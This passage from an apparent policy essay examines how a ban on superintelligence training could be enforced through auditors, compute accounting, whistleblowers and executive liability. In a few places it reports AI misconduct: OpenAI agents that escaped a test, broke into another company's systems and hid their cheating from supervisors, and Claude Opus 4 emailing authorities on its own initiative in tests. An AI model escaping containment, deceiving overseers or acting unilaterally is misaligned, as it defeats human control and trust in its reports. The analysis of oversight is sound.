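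The following month, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits might matter less when an evaluator finds a clear crime than when it only suspects one. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, so an evaluator who found a forbidden training run could go to a prosecutor. But an evaluator is more likely to find something ambiguous, such as a large job with a vague name or a manager who will not discuss a project. Publishing that could embarrass an innocent company and end its relationship with the evaluator. If the company asked for a two-month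 delay to clear up the matter, the evaluator would find it hard to refuse, even though a forbidden run might need only one month.

Outside evaluators are easier to remove than bank examiners, who have a legal right to inspect banks. A developer can let its agreement with an evaluator such as METR expire. Doing so just after a ban took effect would look suspicious, and employees and investors might demand an explanation. A developer could more easily keep the evaluators but show them less.

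### Projects that auditors are not shown

Even bank examiners can miss what a bank leaves out of its reports. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets made by its London office, even though its federal supervisor had about 65 examiners working inside the bank. The examiners could demand almost any record, but they did not know which one to ask for. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the portfolio of bets out of some regular reports, and that the examiners learned its size from newspaper articles.

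Six evaluators from METR would be looking for a group much smaller than a bank's trading operation, in a company whose ordinary work they are still learning to understand. Even the access an employee has may not be enough, because AI companies already restrict their most valuable research to those who need it. Another restricted project would not seem unusual. The evaluators' best chance of finding the project might be a conversation with an engineer who was worried about it.

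Auditors could also look for computing power that a developer has not accounted for. Financial auditors check with a client's bank how much money the client has, rather than relying on the client's word. An AI auditor could similarly ask the cloud provider how much computing power a developer had used and compare the total with the developer's list of projects. This would make the auditor a more independent safeguard, because it would have information that did not come from the developer's management.

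Whether auditors would notice a forbidden project depends on its size. A developer with 300,000 H100 chips has about 110 million chip-days a year. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 0.26% of that. If broken machines, abandoned experiments and careless record-keeping normally leave 2% of the capacity unexplained, auditors could overlook seven such runs a year. A run 100 times as large would take 26% of the capacity, which would be hard to miss.

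The comparison would therefore be most useful if building a superintelligence took a very large share of a company's computers, and it would become less useful as algorithms improved. It would also be weaker at Google, Meta and xAI, where the auditor would have to get the total from the developer's own data center staff. The electric utility could provide a rough outside check on that total, but an extra 0.26% would be too small to distinguish from the difference between a warm summer and a cool one.

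## Whether employees would report a violation

Engineers on a forbidden project would see more of it than any insurer, cloud provider or auditor, and they would not have to rely on what management chose to show them. A large project would also need many engineers, and the company would have to trust every one of them not to report it.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose that 200 people know about a secret project and that each has a 1% chance of disclosing it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one disclosure within a year is one minus the chance that all 200 keep quiet:

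1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

The chance that at least one of 200 employees exposes a violation rises to 98% over two years. The earlier examples gave employees as a group only a 10% chance of exposing one. For 200 people, that 10% would require each person's yearly chance of talking to be about one in 1,900.

The result depends heavily on how many people know and how likely each is to talk. These are the chances of at least one disclosure within a year:

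| People who know | 1% chance each | 0.25% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 92% | 63% |
| 200 | 87% | 39% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 12% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% | 2% |

Nobody has good data on how often individual employees report violations, but one case at a frontier developer allows a rough guess. In spring 2017, Google secretly began building a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees knew about it when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. If 300 people had known for all 16 months, there was one leak in about 400 person-years, or 0.25% per person per year. The true rate could be higher, since Dragonfly was legal and people might be more willing to report a crime, or lower, since this estimate leaves out secrets that never leaked.

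The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016 that an insider's yearly chance of exposing a conspiracy might be as low as four in a million. At that rate, 200 insiders together would have less than one chance in a thousand of exposing a project within a year. But the estimate may be too low, because Grimes counted, for example, all of the roughly 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom knew nothing about the surveillance program he studied.

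The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for insurers and auditors, because the same managers would choose all 200 people and would look for loyalty. Suppose the team is equally likely to be loyal, with each member having a 0.1% chance of talking, or uneasy, with each member having a 1.9% chance. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of a disclosure falls from 87% to 58%, because a loyal team of 200 would probably keep the secret.

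### How many people would have to know

A technician replacing broken chips does not need to know what the finished system is for, and an engineer working on one component might believe the whole project is legal. If 200 people work on the project but only 50 understand that it breaks the ban, the chance of a disclosure at the 1% rate falls to 39%. The other 150 might notice that a colleague had stopped discussing work or that nobody would account for a large block of chips, but they would have little definite to report.

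AI could reduce the number of insiders much further. In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If AI agents replaced nine-tenths of the 200 insiders, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of the other 20 disclosed the violation within a year. If the agents also worked fast enough to finish in six months, the chance would be about 10%. Executives would probably keep the 20 people they trusted most, many of whom would own a lot of company stock. But each of the 20 would know a great deal and make a convincing witness.

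The AI systems might also report a violation or leave evidence of one. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes emailed the police or journalists about apparent wrongdoing if testers had given it the means and told it to take initiative. A company planning a crime could train its agents not to do this, or cut off their email. Eliminating the agents' written records would be harder, because the company's engineers need them to find mistakes. A disloyal engineer could copy those records.

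### Whether anyone would act on a report

A disclosure stops a project only if someone believes it and acts in time. Starting in 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with detailed reasons, that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The SEC failed to stop Madoff, who confessed in December 2008 when he could no longer pay his investors.

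An AI engineer's report might be hard to verify if it rested on a judgment such as "Our new model is better than people at most tasks." The company's own experts would dispute that judgment, and the new AI department might not have enough specialists to settle the matter. A report that the company had carried out a training run of 10^26 operations in March would be more useful to the department, because investigators could check it against the cloud provider's records.

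Suppose the project takes a year and the authorities need six months to investigate and shut it down. Only a disclosure in the first six months could then stop it. With 200 insiders and the 1% annual rate, the chance of at least one disclosure in that time is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the authorities take half of such reports seriously, the chance of stopping the project is about 32%, just above the 30% needed to deter the $1 trillion company in the earlier example. With 50 insiders, the chance of stopping it is 11%. A later report could still lead to punishment, unless the finished system had made the company too useful or too powerful to punish.

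### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on fraud gives some idea of how often employees come forward. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 13% each for journalists and industry-specific regulators, 10% for auditors, 7% for the SEC and 3% for shareholders.

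These figures may understate the role of employees because, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge, an employee might have secretly tipped off the journalist or regulator who got the credit. But the sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed. If a third of all frauds are exposed, employees expose about 6% of the total, and in most of the remaining cases at least a few employees must know something.

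Companies often retaliate against whistleblowers. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or greatly changed their duties. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

Congress tried to protect employees who expose fraud by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had any effect. Financial rewards seem to have been more effective. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million.

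The gap remained after the researchers allowed for several differences between health care and other industries, but there may be others that they could not measure. An early draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found no increase in frivolous suits, despite the common worry that rewards attract false accusations. Rewards may also prevent some frauds. Heemin Lee studied state versions of the False Claims Act and concluded that such laws can help deter fraud (Chicago Booth, *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*).

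### Paying employees to speak or to stay silent

Companies can offer money too. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options, which gain value as the share price rises, at 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misleading accounts between 1996 and 2011. During the misconduct, companies with no whistleblower granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at companies where an employee blew the whistle. Fortune (2017) reported that the misreporting companies cut their grants by 32% after the misconduct stopped.

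Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing. Richard Sloan disagreed in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calling the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. For instance, a fast-growing company might grant many options because it is short of cash and needs to recruit. The options would still matter even if no manager meant them to discourage whistleblowing, because employees who hold valuable options have a reason to keep quiet.

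Employees of AI companies can own valuable shares in their employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after two years, had shares worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. Investors valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion then and $500 billion by October 2025, so a similar holding would probably have been worth several times as much.

Under a ban, employees who own shares in their company would have a strong reason to stay silent, because a successful report could destroy the company. Take an engineer with $5 million in shares who thinks that a report has a 50% chance of getting the company dissolved. The expected loss on the shares is $2.5 million. If the engineer also expects to lose $1.5 million in future pay, the expected cost of reporting is $4 million. A government reward paid only after a successful report would have to exceed $8 million, because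 the engineer has only a 50% chance of receiving it. A senior researcher with $200 million in shares, the same odds and the same lost pay would need about $203 million.

The engineer has more reason to report a violation if somebody else is likely to, because the shares may then become worthless anyway and those who kept quiet could go to prison. Dyck and colleagues found that for many employees who exposed frauds, the main benefit was avoiding legal liability themselves. The Justice Department already uses this fear against price-fixing by promising immunity to the first company that confesses. If a ban offered individuals the same immunity, every member of a secret team would have to worry that a colleague might confess first.

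The Sanders and Casar summary mentions neither immunity nor rewards for employees who report violations. A reward set as a percentage of the fine, as under the False Claims Act, might be worth nothing if the government dissolved the company instead of fining it. Congress could instead promise a fixed sum or a share of the proceeds from selling the company's chips and buildings. An employee who reported that a company had lied to its investors might already qualify for a reward from the SEC, which paid one whistleblower almost $279 million in 2023.

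Owning shares may do less to deter employees from reporting a violation after their company goes public, because they can eventually sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. An engineer who has already sold $5 million worth can also afford to lose their job.

### The laws that protect AI employees

No federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed separate laws for railroads, food companies and other industries, but none for AI. The most important protection is Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

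California added an AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects reports of a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. The largest developers must set up a channel for anonymous reports.

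*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who SB 53 protects. The final version covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not protect an engineer who trained a forbidden model but had no safety duties. Two whistleblower lawyers write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that SB 53 also does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover lost income or compensation for distress.

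Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could go to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. A company that punished them could have to reinstate them and pay them twice their lost wages.

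| | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | In force | Employees in California | Violations of any law |
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers' employees with certain safety duties | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | AI companies' current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, and substantial dangers that the company has not properly addressed |

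Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. But a Senate vote to bring the defense bill to the floor then failed, 50 to 46. POGO, a watchdog group, reported in September that senators might go straight into negotiations with the House using the committee's version of the defense bill, which would leave out the amendment unless the negotiators added it. Grassley's original bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

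Congress could also weaken the existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law might displace SB 53's protections. It would be less likely to displace Section 1102.5, which applies to all employers and is not an AI law.

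### What a ban would change

An employee today can know that a project is very dangerous but have no crime to report. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government.

A ban would close much of this gap by making the dangerous project illegal. Three existing laws would then become more useful:

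- Section 1102.5 would protect any employee in California who reported the violation to the government, whether or not the employee worked on safety.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer could therefore hand over the records of a forbidden training run.
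- Retaliating against someone who truthfully tells a law enforcement officer about a federal crime is itself a crime, with a maximum sentence of 10 years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that this rule does not cover a report to Congress.

Employees might still have no violation to report if a company obeyed the wording of the ban but defeated its purpose. For example, an engineer might see managers choose tests on which a model is bound to do badly, but the company's lawyers have approved the tests. Grassley's bill would help because it also covers reports of dangers. But Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's requirement that the company has failed to respond appropriately, since an employer could point to any response, however superficial. A safety office and extensive test results might be enough to defeat the employee's claim.

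Gitau and colleagues, who work with a group that supports AI whistleblowers, also found that the bill would leave out some of the best-placed witnesses. For example, METR's evaluators inside Anthropic work for METR, not the developer, so the bill might not protect them. The bill does not mention immigration status, although an immigrant engineer who loses a job may have to leave the country. Courts have not settled whether fired employees can recover shares they had not fully earned.

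Even a good whistleblower law works slowly. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a planned product. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Under Grassley's bill, whistleblowers would have to prove only that their report contributed to their dismissal. A lawsuit could still last longer than a secret project.

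### What AI employees have done so far

Departing OpenAI employees used to risk losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement that barred them from ever disparaging the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he revealed this in an online comment on May 11, 2024, and the news site Vox published an investigation six days later. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not take back anyone's shares. OpenAI later dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard agreement.

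One person's refusal undid the policy within about a week. But the case also shows how well a company can buy silence. More than 500 people may have signed, and the practice seems to have begun in 2017. If they had kept quiet for an average of only one year, and each had a 1% yearly chance of speaking out, the chance of nobody speaking out would have been less than 1%. With a 0.1% yearly chance each, it would have been about 61%. Both figures treat their decisions as independent, which they hardly were, because they all had the same reason to stay silent. They were also hiding an unfair contract, which is much less alarming than a forbidden superintelligence.

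In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, called for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Six of them did not give their names. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, but no resulting action has become public.

More AI company insiders are speaking out anonymously, though this has perhaps become less safe. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, collected 16 cases from the year to February 2026 in which insiders had spoken to journalists anonymously. In one of them, OpenAI's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with staff emails and internal messages to find out who had had access to the information. An employee who anonymously exposed a crime their company was hiding would have to expect at least as thorough a search.

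The largest employee statement so far is "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition for an international system to slow AI development. Its more than 1,200 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But it does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the government to be able to organize one if necessary. The signatures show that worry about AI that designs its own successors is widespread, even among executives, but someone who signed would not necessarily report their employer.

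Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, one of the employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, said that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Someone who holds that view and publicly supports a ban would probably report a violation, so a company planning one would keep such people away from it.

Other worried employees have left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

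LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties began negotiating an AI safety bill largely because of Coxon's resignation. But employees who resign can no longer see what the company does. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. If many follow that advice before a ban takes effect, the companies will have fewer people who would report a violation. If they leave after it takes effect, a sudden wave of resignations from one team could alert investigators.

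### Employees who want their company to win

Many employees may think a secret project is justified. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. The employees sided with an executive against the board responsible for supervising him, although they had no crime to hide.

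An engineer might also believe that a rival was cheating and would be less careful. Reporting the project would then seem to hand superintelligence to that rival. Executives could encourage this belief, since nobody on the team could check what the rival was doing. They could also tell the team that the government secretly approved, or that the system would cure diseases and Congress would soon repeal the ban. People who had worked on the project for a few months would have another reason to accept such arguments, because going to the police would mean confessing to a crime.

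Employees have often kept corporate secrets for years out of ordinary loyalty and routine. DuPont's staff kept quiet about PFOA for well over a decade, and Volkswagen's emissions software ran for years before outside researchers noticed something wrong. In 1963 the top lawyer of Brown & Williamson, an American tobacco company, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive. The public learned of the memo in 1994, after a paralegal at a law firm working for the company had secretly copied thousands of its documents. An AI company might need to keep a violation secret for only a year or two.

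## Whether personal liability would restrain directors and executives

Corporate secrets such as the tobacco company's memo last because senior people decide to keep them. A forbidden AI project would also need someone senior to approve the computing power, pick the team and deflect awkward questions. If that person risked financial ruin or prison, the company might obey the ban even though its owners would profit from breaking it.

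### Whether a fine is a price

Some legal scholars think managers should break certain laws when doing so is profitable. Easterbrook and Fischel (1982) started a long dispute with two footnotes in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, where they argued that the penalty for breaking a rule shows how much a company should spend on obeying it. If obeying costs $10 million and the expected penalty is $4 million, then on this view managers who obey waste $6 million of their shareholders' money. Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that managers in such cases "not only may but also should violate the rules" (quoted in Elhauge 2005, *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*).

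Easterbrook and Fischel made an exception for acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder. It is unclear whether building superintelligence would qualify. A training run of 10^25 operations would have been legal the day before the ban, but risking everyone's life might well count as wrong in itself. An executive who was sure the system was safe would consider breaking the ban only a technical violation.

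Delaware's courts, which set the rules for directors of most large American companies, do not accept profit as a reason to break the law. Their best-known statement of this came in a case about Massey Energy, a coal company that thought it understood mine safety better than the inspectors did. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and shareholders sued the directors and executives. Strine (2011) wrote in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Delaware allows corporations only for lawful business, so a director who knowingly makes the corporation break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the shareholders gain. Directors who dislike a law may lobby against it but must try to obey it in the meantime.

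Elhauge gives a practical reason for this rule. A small business owner who breaks the law has to face the neighbors' disapproval and a guilty conscience. Shareholders of a large company seldom know what it is doing, and nobody blames them personally, so they will tend to favor profitable crimes that many of them would never commit themselves. Making managers personally liable offsets the pressure from shareholders.

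Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, also reject the comparison of a penalty with a price. A tax on each ton of pollution is a price, because the state has estimated the harm and lets the company decide how much to pollute. Legislators ban bribing foreign officials because they can tell that bribery does more harm than good, even without knowing how much harm each bribe does. They set the penalty to deter bribery, so a company that weighs its profit against the penalty is not weighing it against an estimate of the harm, even if the state catches every violator.

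A ban on superintelligence fits their argument well, since nobody can put a dollar value on the danger and dissolving a company is plainly not a fee. But the rule against profitable crime has exceptions. According to Elhauge, managers may escape liability if they break a law to test its meaning, or if they have to break it to prevent great harm to other people. If a company had a bold reading of the ban, its lawyers would cite the exception for testing a law. A founder who thought a careless rival was about to finish first might claim to be preventing harm. A court would probably reject that defense after Congress had outlawed the project, but the founder might sincerely believe it.

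### How directors became responsible for finding out

The Massey rule covers directors who know about a crime, and the duty of oversight reaches those who should have found out. That duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the law.

Until 1996, directors with no reason for suspicion had little obligation to look for wrongdoing. That year Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement between the health care company Caremark and shareholders who blamed its directors for illegal payments to doctors. In *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is complying with the law. But they would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure", and he called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The Caremark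 shareholders had almost no evidence against the directors, and the settlement mostly gave them promises of better supervision.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test under which directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. In either case, they must have known they were neglecting their duty. The court called such knowing neglect bad faith and treated it as disloyalty to the company.

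Bad faith matters because directors usually owe no damages for carelessness. Delaware law lets companies waive these damages in their charters, and Spamann, a Harvard law professor, notes that large American companies routinely do so. Elhauge estimates that well over 90% of Delaware corporations have such a waiver. The waiver cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a director who sincerely but incompetently tried to monitor AI training would owe no damages, while one who deliberately did not try could owe them.

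Shareholders won very few of these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Its board had no committee on food safety and no procedure for receiving reports on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed and, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), held that judges may infer bad faith if a board made no effort to stay informed about a legal issue "intrinsically critical" to the business. Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out, so the duty also binds private companies.

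A lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for airplane safety and did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million.

In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a judge extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. Officers must watch for trouble in their own area and report it upward. This could matter under a superintelligence ban, because a head of research is much more likely than an outside director to know what the company is training. Officers also have less protection than directors, because a charter can waive damages for their carelessness when shareholders sue on their own behalf, but not when somebody sues on the company's behalf.

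### Why most claims fail

Oversight claims belong to the company, and shareholders bring them on its behalf. To win damages, they must show four things:

1. The present directors cannot fairly decide whether the company should sue.
2. The company broke the law and lost money as a result.
3. The directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or ignored its warnings.
4. The directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

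Shareholders need specific facts before they can question witnesses, and they get most of them from board minutes. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can demand, mainly to formal board papers. A project that executives were hiding from the board would not appear in those papers.

A claim that survives may still be worth little. The Massey shareholders' expert put the company's losses from the disaster at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Strine thought the claims against the directors and executives were worth far less, because it would be hard to prove what each person knew, insurers might refuse to pay if it were proved, and even wealthy directors could not cover such losses. Massey then merged with a competitor, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017) that the shareholders had lost their right to sue because they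 no longer owned Massey shares. No court decided whether the directors had done wrong.

Meta's directors faced a similar case. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and others of letting Facebook break a privacy order, and wanted them to repay about $8 billion in fines and costs. The trial began in Delaware in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day for $190 million, a little over 2% of the amount claimed.

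Another problem is that a profitable crime may leave no damages to recover. Bubb and Cohen explain that this can happen if a court subtracts the company's gains from its losses. They want Delaware to ignore the gains, and Elhauge doubts that courts would let managers subtract them anyway. If the state dissolved an AI company, a court-appointed receiver could sue its former leaders, but ten directors with $20 million each could pay only $200 million, or 0.02% of the value of a $1 trillion company.

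### What a board would have to do under a ban

A ban would give AI companies' directors a duty to monitor the risk of superintelligence, which they mostly lack today. Delaware courts hardly ever hold directors liable for failing to monitor a risk that doesn't involve breaking the law. Bubb and Cohen give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose collapse in 2023 was a disaster for its shareholders but fell outside the duty of oversight. A board that ignores the risk of superintelligence today probably doesn't breach that duty either. A ban would make that risk a legal one, and the threat of dissolution would make it critical even to Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

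Under *Marchand* and the Boeing decision, a cautious board would probably take at least these steps:

- Make one committee responsible for compliance with the ban, and have it meet regularly.
- Require reports on every large training run and on the abilities of every new model, including models used only inside the company.
- Let safety staff and engineers report to the committee without going through the chief executive.
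- Decide in advance who can stop a training run, and record what the committee did about each warning.

A board could also check how the company pays people. Bubb and Cohen describe a trucking company that carefully records how long its drivers work but pays them for deliveries they can make only by driving illegally long hours. An AI company would have the same problem if it monitored its training runs but gave its head of research a bonus for beating every rival's model.

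Massey shows that a board committee can achieve little. To settle an earlier lawsuit, the company set up a committee on safety and the environment in 2008 that had to report to the board every quarter. Federal inspectors cited the company's mines for more violations in 2009 than in 2008, and the explosion followed in 2010. The directors said the number had risen only because inspectors were stricter. An AI company's board could similarly explain away a worrying test result, and a judge would ask only whether the board had made a good-faith effort.

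The law may even discourage a board from looking hard for problems. Directors must respond to a warning once it reaches them, but if none does, shareholders have trouble proving that the directors knew anything. *Marchand* exposes directors to liability if they have no reporting system for a critical risk, but a board can still choose a weak one. Bubb and Cohen propose making directors liable for gross negligence in monitoring legal compliance and barring companies from waiving the damages.

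Honest executives may have little to report if they do not understand their own systems. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test also tried to hide their cheating from human supervisors. Directors who learned of such an incident late would not be liable if they had made a real effort to stay informed.

### Criminal charges

Prison is a more serious threat than damages to someone who has billions of dollars or good insurance. Prosecutors could use three kinds of charge:

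| Charge | Whom it could reach | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing violation of the ban | Anyone involved | The person knew about the forbidden project | 20 years |
| Responsible corporate officer | Executives with power over the activity | The person could have prevented the violation and did not | 1 year for a first offense under food and drug law |
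| False certification of accounts | Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies | The person knew the report was false or misleading | 10 years, or 20 if willful |

The Sanders and Casar proposal would also punish attempts to break the ban. Convicting someone of an attempt normally requires proof of intent, so prosecutors would need messages or witnesses to show what an executive had planned. A chief executive who only told the research team to "do whatever it takes" would be hard to convict.

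The responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids this difficulty. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him by letter, and found more signs in a later inspection. Park said he had left the matter to capable subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He was fined $250, but penalties have since become harsher. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

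Under such a rule, an AI executive could not escape liability by avoiding information. But courts are reluctant to impose long sentences on people who did not know the facts that made their conduct illegal, so Congress would probably have to create a separate, minor offense for executives who failed to prevent a violation. The Sanders and Casar summary does not mention such an offense.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and it makes false certification a crime. They could go to prison if they signed a report knowing that it hid a forbidden project important to investors. This would now apply at Anthropic as well as at Alphabet and Meta. The act would not necessarily cover the head of research who ran the project, since that person does not sign the reports.

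### How often executives go to prison

Prosecutors often punish a company without charging anyone who worked there. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined about 300 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which the Justice Department settled with a company instead of convicting it. The department prosecuted individual employees in only about a third of these cases, and many of those prosecuted were middle managers.

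Prosecutions in the oversight cases had similar results. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The felony trial of Blue Bell's former chief executive ended without a verdict, and he later accepted a misdemeanor conviction and a $100,000 fine. In 2015, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, who ran Massey, of conspiring to break mine safety rules, a misdemeanor for which he spent a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of felonies that could have brought a much longer sentence.

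Blankenship's trial also shows how hard it is to prove what a powerful executive intended. In 2005 he wrote to mine superintendents that they should ignore any request to do anything except "run coal". His examples included building overcasts, which help ventilate a mine. A week later he wrote again that he had not meant that profits came before safety. Strine thought it was hard to predict whether anyone could prove that Blankenship had knowingly encouraged lawbreaking.

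Prosecutors can do better when executives have lied to get money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, received a 25-year sentence in 2024, less than 18 months after the exchange collapsed. Several of his closest colleagues testified against him. Prosecutors have had less success with the false certification law. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under it, was acquitted on every charge in 2005 even though former HealthSouth finance chiefs testified against him.

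These cases began after something had gone visibly wrong. A secret training run might leave no victims, so prosecutors would need someone to disclose it before they could start a case.

### Britain's experiment with named managers

Britain tried to make executives easier to blame after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators often could not establish who had been responsible for a bank's mistakes. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each bank must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for which activity. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that activity, but they must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

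Regulators have punished few people this way. In 2018 a botched computer upgrade at the bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620. Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision. Prosecutors do not appear to have used this law.

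The regime may still have changed how managers behave. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, most of the firms and managers surveyed reported improvements, and managers described clearer responsibilities and more careful record-keeping. But they had an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its policy worked, and the review didn't compare their banks with similar ones outside the regime.

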